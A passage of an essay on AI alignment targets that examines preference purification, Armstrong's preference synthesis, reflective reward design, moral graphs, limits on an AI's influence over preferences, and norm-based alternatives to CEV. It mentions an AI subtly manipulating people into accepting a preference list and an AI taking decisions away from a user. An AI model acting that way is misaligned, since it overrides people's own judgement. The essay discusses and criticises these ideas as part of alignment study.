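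In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the wider practice of *preference purification*. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. They argue that this pictures a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's wishes before they become choices. Psychology gives us no reason to think such an agent exists. A man who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is nearer the till may have made no error of reasoning. Even if he reasoned perfectly, he might still feel more like cake when he saw it first.

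The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in the same year, in *On the Econ Within*, that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. This seems right for ordinary errors. If Ruth buys a brand because she misread the price, we can say what she would have bought otherwise without imagining a wiser Ruth inside her. But the reply only covers errors we can identify independently. It doesn't show that removing every error would leave one consistent set of preferences, and Ruth's breakfast and evening choices might both remain. An economist who then counts only the breakfast choices is making the kind of value judgement that Hobhouse found hidden in Bosanquet's "real" will.

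### Using people's views of their own mistakes

Ruth is the obvious person to ask which of her choices are mistakes. Stuart Armstrong proposed something like this in a 2019 research agenda, discussed in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). An AI would do most of the work of inferring a person's preferences, but people would first have to build the right assumptions into it.

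Armstrong's main assumption is that people's preferences exist in their mental models, not in their behaviour. If Ruth imagines tomorrow with and without a cough, and would rather be without it, she has a *partial preference*, which compares two situations that differ in one respect. The AI would learn these preferences by asking her short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation might create new ones. It would weight each preference by how strongly she feels it. It would also ask about her *meta-preferences*, which are her preferences about her preferences, and use them to raise or lower the weights. Then it would add up the weighted preferences.

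Suppose Ruth's wish for a cigarette has a weight of 6 and her wish to avoid the cough has a weight of 4. She also wishes the craving had less influence on her. If the AI halves the weight of the craving, the weights favour not smoking by 4 to 3. If it reduces the craving's weight by a quarter, they favour smoking by 4.5 to 4. Ruth told the AI that she wanted the craving to count for less, but she didn't say how much less, and she may have no view about that. The comparison also assumes that her wishes lie on one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that such scales ignore the possibility that some values can't be compared in this way.

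Armstrong acknowledges that the AI constructs the result, partly through arbitrary choices, and doesn't claim that the AI discovers it. He hopes that different reasonable choices would all avoid disasters, much as Yudkowsky hoped that different good rules would all lead to good outcomes. In Ruth's case, though, a small difference in the rule decides whether she smokes.

Her answers may not be stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann had already collected reasons to doubt that people's views of their own rationality can settle the matter. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambling, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change how people describe their values, and people tend to overlook their own biases. Ruth may call smoking a mistake after a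 coughing fit and one of her few pleasures after a good dinner, and the AI would have to decide which answer to believe.

Taking Ruth's words as sincere requires an assumption that her behaviour can't prove, but nearly everyone makes it, and conversation would be impossible without it. Treating her considered view as more authoritative than her craving is a value judgement and is more controversial, as Watson's objection to Frankfurt showed. Deciding that the craving should lose half its weight rather than a quarter is another value judgement, one that most people would want Ruth to make herself.

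Even if an AI correctly identified what Ruth wants, that would not settle who should decide. If it concludes that she wants not to smoke, and predicts that she will smoke on 8 evenings out of 10 anyway, it can serve her wishes better by making the decision for her. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves warn that a robot that best served an irrational human's preferences would take control away from that person. Armstrong also recognises in his agenda that people tend to reject a list of their true preferences when a machine presents them with one. He suggests involving people in drawing up the list, but he also considers letting the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting it, whereas Berlin's officials had to argue with Pavel.

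Ruth sometimes thinks she is making a mistake, which gives the AI some evidence of what she wants, but the novice may never think so, whichever life she chooses.

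## Asking people to reflect, and alignment targets without an ideal will

If an AI can't predict what Ruth would conclude about smoking after careful thought, it could help her think it through. She would then state her conclusion herself, so nobody would have to trust a simulation of her. Several research groups have built systems for this using *large language models*, programs that learn to write and converse from huge amounts of text.

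Most researchers take a simpler approach. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "value". They rely on preferences instead, which can reduce a value to a choice between two outputs. Some researchers now have other AI models make these choices instead of people.

### A conversation about respect

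Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada what it means for a computer character to behave respectfully. The character lives on a small grid of apples and garbage with three others, and each of the four owns an orchard. It earns points for picking apples and nothing for picking up garbage. Each participant had a conversation with a language model:

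1. The participant watches a few contrasting examples and says whether the character was respectful, and why.
2. The model guesses which features the participant was relying on and suggests others to consider.
3. The participant says whether those features matter, and can go back once and revise the earlier answers.
4. The model picks the example it is least sure about and asks about that one too.

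The model then used the whole conversation to judge new examples. It achieved a *balanced accuracy* of 68%. This measure averages accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing scores 50%. A similar system without the reflective conversation scored 59%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 5 to 13 points. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid everyone. The reflective system was right 65% of the time and the other system 53%, with an interval for the difference of 4 to 27 points.

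People meant very different things by "respectful". One participant cared only about whether the characters stayed in their own orchards, while three others used seven features each. A model that learned from everyone's answers together scored 48%, no better than guessing. This is a good reason to ask people individually, although even the reflective system was wrong about a third of the time.

It is less clear whether the conversations found a definition of respect that people already had. In interviews, several participants said they started with a simple idea, such as staying in one's own orchard, and widened it after seeing the examples. Five reconsidered their definitions because of the model's suggestions.

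The accuracy figures can't settle this, because participants talked to the model before giving the answers it had to predict. Suppose the model suggests that a respectful character would pick up garbage, and a participant who had never thought about garbage agrees. Her answers and the model's predictions will then both take garbage into account, so the model will predict her answers better than a system that never raised the subject. Blair and colleagues think reflection also helps people with fixed opinions to express them. That may well be true, but to separate this effect from the model's influence on people's opinions, the researchers would need to know how people judged the examples before the conversation.

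### Finding a value or forming one

Repeating the exercise a month later would show whether a person's answer lasts. If she ignores garbage the second time, the first conversation probably gave her only a passing idea. But an answer that the conversation created can also last, just as the novice would stay content in whichever life she took up.

Researchers could learn more by changing the order of the questions and suggestions. Suppose they toss a coin for each of 200 people to decide whether the model suggests garbage or boundaries first. If 70% of the garbage-first group and 30% of the boundaries-first group end up caring about garbage, then, leaving chance aside, at least 40% of people would have answered differently if the coin had landed the other way. If the figures are 90% and 88%, at least 78% would care about garbage in either order. It would then be reasonable to say that most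 people already cared about it, or were ready to as soon as somebody mentioned it.

Using a different model would test whether a person's answer depends on the interviewer. Different answers would be a clear warning, but matching answers would be weaker evidence if both models had learned from similar text and made the same suggestions. Blair and colleagues' study doesn't include any of these tests. Each participant had one conversation with GPT-3.5, now an old model.

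An experiment on shoppers, which Blair and colleagues cite, did vary the order of the tasks and check people's preferences later. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences* (2014), John Hauser, Songting Dong and Min Ding had people describe what they wanted in a car or a mobile phone and make realistic choices between products, in varying orders. One to three weeks later, they asked which products people would consider. The descriptions predicted these answers better when people had made the choices first. Describing their wishes too early even seemed to make people worse at describing them afterwards.

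This is encouraging for reflection, which produced answers that lasted at least a few weeks. It also shows that the order can matter, and that starting by asking people what they want isn't always harmless. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research finding that choosing something made people like it more, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. If that holds for conversations too, a model would have little effect on whether people want to escape a burning building, but much more on which vocation someone wants if she has never been able to decide.

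### Which value is wiser?

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked a representative sample of 500 Americans to compare values as well as state them. The trial used three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should respond, and summarised as a value what the participant thought ChatGPT should pay attention to. Participants then read about people who had moved from one such value to another, and said whether those people had become wiser.

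The result is a *moral graph*, in which an arrow runs from one value to another that participants considered wiser in the same situation. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not voted their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people as experts.

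This avoids a difficulty with CEV, which requires predicting the end of a very long process of reflection. A participant in the trial only has to judge one step, and can read what it involves. But a good enough story can make many different steps look like growth. In one story, a woman who prized her independence comes to see that obedience has freed her from vanity. In another, a nun who prized obedience comes to see that she was afraid of deciding for herself. If participants called both women wiser, the graph would have arrows in both directions between independence and obedience, and we couldn't use it to advise the novice.

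Participants may also call a change wise because they already hold the value it leads to, as people did when they judged which changes revealed a stranger's true self. Researchers could check this by writing equally sympathetic stories about changes in both directions and giving each to different people. The 89% figures are good evidence that people found the process fair, but people can be satisfied with a fair process even if it helped create the result.

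The three people who wrote up the trial later helped write a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes that AI systems and institutions use *thick models of value*, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things she values. A ranking of preferences records neither. When someone puts her career before her relationships, for example, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

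Edelman and colleagues point out that economists who try to correct preferences need an outside view of what counts as full information or a distorting condition. This criticism is fair, but it seems to apply to their own proposal too. They want to separate changes of value that a person "would endorse upon reflection" from drift caused by pressure or manipulation, which requires someone to define good reflection. They hope to take that definition from philosophical accounts of moral learning, and they admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

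They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. If the novice said she wanted to stay because leaving would make her aunt furious, such a model might classify this as pressure rather than as one of her values. But it would accept both "I want to serve God here" and "I want to make my own way in the city" as values.

### Drafting a statement for a group

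In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues report experiments with 5,734 people in Britain that used a language model to help small groups find a common position on political questions. Each member writes down their opinion. The AI drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the predictions to choose one. The members then criticise that statement, and the AI revises it.

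Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased, and their views often moved closer together during the process. The researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population. This shows that the method can work again with new people, but it doesn't show whether the same people would reach the same statement twice.

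The statement may express an agreement that nobody had noticed. Anne, Bernard and Claire disagree about whether to build a school, a bridge or a clinic, but a mediator might notice that all three complained about how long the children's walk takes. But the mediator could also write that the village should "put its money where the need is greatest", which all three could sign while still disagreeing about every project.

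One way to tell would be to give the same opinions and criticisms to a second mediator. If the villagers signed the first mediator's statement in favour of the school, but would also have happily signed the second's in favour of the bridge, then neither statement simply reported what they already wanted together. They might still have good reason to act on the one they signed. Rousseau's lawgiver could draft laws but needed the people's consent. A group that discusses and approves a draft has made a decision, even if it had no common will beforehand.

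### When the system changes the person who judges it

A system that talks to people to learn what they want can also change what they want. Conversations with AI can shift people's political opinions, for example. People's values may be harder to change than their opinions about policy, but this is still a reason to worry whenever a persuasive system suggests what someone might care about and then records the answer.

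Software can influence people without arguing with them. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which researchers changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw, and the emotions in the users' own posts shifted. The effects were tiny, and what people post is only loosely related to what they want. It also cites a more relevant study, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Those who left became less politically polarised and reported being slightly happier. Afterwards, they also placed a lower value on having Facebook. How much someone values Facebook thus depends partly on whether she has been using it, so asking her won't give an answer that is independent of the product.

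The same problem can affect a whole society. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, lists ways AI could weaken the general will, including the erosion of personal and collective will and private control of public debate. Rousseau wanted each citizen to think for himself. If a million citizens asked the same AI model how to vote, they could all share the model's mistakes even if none of them belonged to a faction.

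In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues formally model a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI's actions can alter. As *Constructive Alignment* explains, they show that each familiar training method implicitly favours the preferences a person has at a particular time. Learning from demonstrations favours early preferences. Learning from people's ratings of an AI's behaviour favours later ones, which the AI may already have influenced. A recommendation system that maximises engagement favours whatever the person wants at that moment.

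Under one cautious rule, the AI would act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in the model. Doing nothing always passes this test, and often few other actions do. If the novice asks for help finding a room in the city, the woman she would become there might be grateful, but the nun she would otherwise become might regard it as a disaster. The AI would have to refuse, and it would also have to refuse to help her prepare for her vows.

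*Constructive Alignment* tries to allow more than this. One of its requirements is that a person should endorse what happened from the standpoint of her final preferences. It writes this as

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)<\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here *τ* is the whole course of events, *θ*<sub>T</sub> is what she wants at the end, and *D*<sub>refl</sub> measures how much she would then wish that things had gone differently. *D*<sub>refl</sub> must stay below a chosen limit, *ε*<sub>refl</sub>. This is a sensible test for ordinary regret, since an app that kept Ruth awake every night would fail it if she resented the lost sleep. But the novice's life in the convent and her life in the city would both pass. Successful indoctrination would pass too, because it would also change the wants by which she later judges it.

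The proposal therefore adds a limit on influence. It compares the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, and sums the gaps over time. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the novice talks to an AI assistant every week, and we can score her wish for city life from 0 to 10.

| Month | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
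| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The gaps add up to 6, so a limit of 5 would forbid this and a limit of 7 would allow it. A separate cap applies to the gap at any one time and is meant to control the speed of change. As written, it limits only the distance, since a cap of 3 would allow a jump of 3 points in one afternoon.

A more serious fault is that the formula compares averages. Suppose that by month 3 the assistant is equally likely to have pushed her score up to 7 or down to 1. The average is 4, the same as without the assistant, so the measured influence is zero even though the assistant was certain to change her mind. Researchers could fix this by comparing the whole range of outcomes.

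Choosing the baseline is harder. If the novice would otherwise have spent those months talking to a cousin from the city, her scores might have gone from 3 to 4, then 5, then 6. The gaps would add up to only 2, and the assistant would look almost harmless. *Constructive Alignment* says the right baseline depends on context, and suggests that for education it might be a human tutor.

Two further requirements are easier to accept. The system shouldn't make people's factual mistakes worse, and when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. The first would protect the man at Mill's bridge, and the second would at least stop an assistant from steering the novice into vows she couldn't undo.

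But according to the proposal itself, a limit on influence is a poor guide when someone's present path involves addiction or discrimination, where changing her preferences might be right. The framework, again by the proposal's account, doesn't determine which changes count as improvements. That takes a further value judgement, which can't come from the final preferences because they are among the things that changed.

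### Norms in place of an ideal will

Some researchers would rather align AI with something other than a person's ideal will. Suppose the convent has an AI librarian, and the novice asks it for a memoir by a woman who left the order. It seems possible to say how a librarian should behave without first finding out whether the novice truly wills to be a nun.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated. Their argument also counts against CEV. If preferences leave out much of what people value, and some values don't fit on a common scale, then improving someone's preferences needn't produce a single ranking for an AI to follow. A negotiated standard doesn't need such a ranking, because people who want different things can still agree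 on a rule. For example, librarians give readers the books they ask for, whatever the librarians think of the readers' plans.

Role standards can conflict, however. The convent may also expect its librarian to support the novices' training, which the abbess thinks the memoir would disrupt. The sisters could meet to settle the matter, but the librarian has to answer the novice this afternoon, so it would have to guess what they would agree to after hearing one another's reasons. This is a small extrapolation, and much safer than CEV's because it concerns one rule and the sisters can correct it next week. But even if the sisters met, someone would have to consider what future novices would accept, since they can't attend.

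Kazeev and Phan (2026) object in *Position* that people with bad values may negotiate bad standards. If everyone at the meeting thinks novices should never read anything critical of the order, the procedure will produce a ban. Defenders can require that the negotiation be fair and give the novice a real say, but they then need an account of fairness that doesn't come from the negotiation. One popular account is that a procedure is fair if everyone would accept it on reflection.

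*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, puts less weight on agreement and starts from how people already judge conduct to be appropriate or inappropriate. These judgements depend on context, change over time, and are often automatic and partly arbitrary, but they help people live together without constant conflict. A librarian guided by such judgements could hand over the memoir in a city library and follow the house rule in the convent.

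In 2025, Leibo and colleagues made the case against ideal agreement more explicit by rejecting what they called the axiom of rational convergence, the idea that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They think disagreement is normal and that designers should plan for it. A defender of CEV can answer that CEV applies only where people's wishes converge, so lasting disagreement would just narrow its scope. That is true, but CEV would be of little use if people's wishes hardly converge, and the librarian would still need a rule for what to do this afternoon.

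Appropriateness has more trouble with revising norms. In some places, people once considered it appropriate to return escaped slaves to their owners, and a system that followed local conventions would have helped to catch them. That convention caused conflict, but we can't rely on conflict to explain why a convention is bad, because an injustice that the authorities enforce thoroughly may cause very little. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that preferences can show that people stopped accepting slavery, but not that this was progress. If we explain the progress by saying that people who understood slavery properly would reject it, we are again appealing to what people would want if they knew more.

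We can instead say that slavery is wrong because of what it does to slaves. This seems to be a better explanation, and it doesn't mention anyone's ideal will. But it is a moral claim, and a system that relies on it is no longer just following the norms of its society.

### A floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan are willing to fix some standards in advance. In their paper's full title, they urge developers to align AI to our aspirations and not our flaws. They want every system to be competent at helping users, as long as it remains accurate, honest and lawful, and they call these requirements a floor. Above it, systems can adapt to different cultures and values. In their terms, competence is the *objective* and the other three are *constraints*, so a system can't trade away a little honesty for a better result, and it declines if it can't help within the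 constraints.

They argue in part that popular preferences are often bad. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. An AI that adopted such attitudes would help preserve physical punishment and bribery.

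Kazeev and Phan also argue against CEV. They say that it still defines the right answer by what humanity would want, so someone would have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation. People can already test a system's accuracy by comparing its forecasts with what happens. CEV also requires an accurate and competent system from the start, because a system that gets facts wrong can't work out what people would want if they knew more. And a system following CEV would deceive people if it found that idealised people approved of some kindly deception, such as a doctor's assistant exaggerating a drug's chances of success so that patients take it regularly. Kazeev and Phan forbid such deception however much good it would do.

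Requiring honesty settles part of the librarian's problem. The librarian may decline to fetch the memoir, but it may not falsely tell the novice that another reader has borrowed it. We can know this without knowing anything about her vocation, which is an advantage over trying to compute her ideal will.

The floor doesn't determine whether the librarian should decline. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by how well the system serves the user's goal, and treat contested goals as matters of legitimate disagreement above the floor. When Ruth asks for help planning her evening, she may have two goals, a cigarette now and a clear chest tomorrow. An accurate, honest and lawful assistant could serve either one competently.

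The floor also seems to exclude less than Kazeev and Phan hope. They note that physical punishment of children at home is still lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Suppose a father in one of them knows that it may harm his son and wants obedience anyway. An assistant could advise him accurately, honestly, lawfully and, for his purpose, competently, but most of us would want it to refuse. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful requests should remain, but those limits need some other justification, such as the child's interests.

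Kazeev and Phan offer some sensible rules for when the four requirements conflict. A system may help write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If a law requires it to leave something out, it should omit as little as it can and disclose the omission where the law allows. Kazeev and Phan also admit that perfect honesty would drive users to other products. They would therefore hold AI to a standard somewhat higher than the surrounding society's, though someone has to decide how much higher, and tighten it as institutions allow.

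Kazeev and Phan describe the floor as what people aspire to "when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter". They want researchers to develop systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences, a standard close to the ones Sidgwick and Railton proposed. Their heading "Build the AI We Wish We Were" also resembles the condition in Yudkowsky's definition of CEV that we be more the people we wished we were.

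They could drop these appeals and rely on their other argument, that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules are useful for almost any goal. They compare these qualities to what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever their plans are. The argument works very well for accuracy, since the nun and the city-dweller would both want the right train times. It is weaker for honesty towards other people. A salesman has a strong reason to want an assistant that is honest with him, but he may be glad if it is less honest with his customers. To explain why it should be honest with them too, we have to consider the customers' interests or ask what rule everyone could accept.

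### Letting people choose their own goals

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also replaces CEV's distant target with nearer ones. It argues that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. It objects to CEV because human flourishing may have no coherent endpoint to extrapolate, and because many different people and organisations will build and use AI for their own purposes. Developers can therefore work on helping people now, without first deciding where humanity would end up after ideal reflection.

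The authors know that a machine that promotes flourishing could easily become paternalistic. As a safeguard, they say that users and communities should decide what the system pursues. One person may choose an assistant that just follows instructions, while another may authorise hers to help bring her actions into line with her higher-order goals. This answers much of Berlin's complaint, because the assistant acts on a choice the person has actually made.

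The difficulty comes when Ruth later makes a conflicting choice. At breakfast, she tells her assistant not to order cigarettes, whatever she says later. That evening, she tells it to order some. *Positive Alignment* calls for future systems to resist, when necessary, short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals, while leaving users in charge of those goals. If the assistant always obeys the latest instruction, it can't help Ruth resist a craving, but if it always holds her to the earlier one, she has no way to change her mind. To choose between the instructions on their merits, it would have to judge which of them she would endorse on reflection.

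The paper suggests measuring success partly by whether people move from impulsive desires to reflective ones, and by whether an assistant builds the skills a person needs to manage without it. The second measure is easier to apply, since we can take the assistant away and see how the person does. The first requires someone to classify her desires as impulsive or reflective, and a person who has thought hard about her life may still decide to keep smoking because she enjoys it.

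Ruth could avoid some of this by choosing a rule for changing her instructions. For example, she might tell the assistant to wait a day before obeying any request to lift the ban. If she still wants the cigarettes the next evening, it orders them. The assistant doesn't have to identify which Ruth is the real one, and she can cancel the arrangement by waiting a day.

A rule like this helps most when one of the two wishes soon passes. Suppose the novice asked the librarian in January to help her keep to her vocation, and asks for the memoir in June. Even if she has to wait a month, she may want the book just as much, and the librarian will still have to decide whether she is being tempted away from her vocation or has begun to doubt that she has one.
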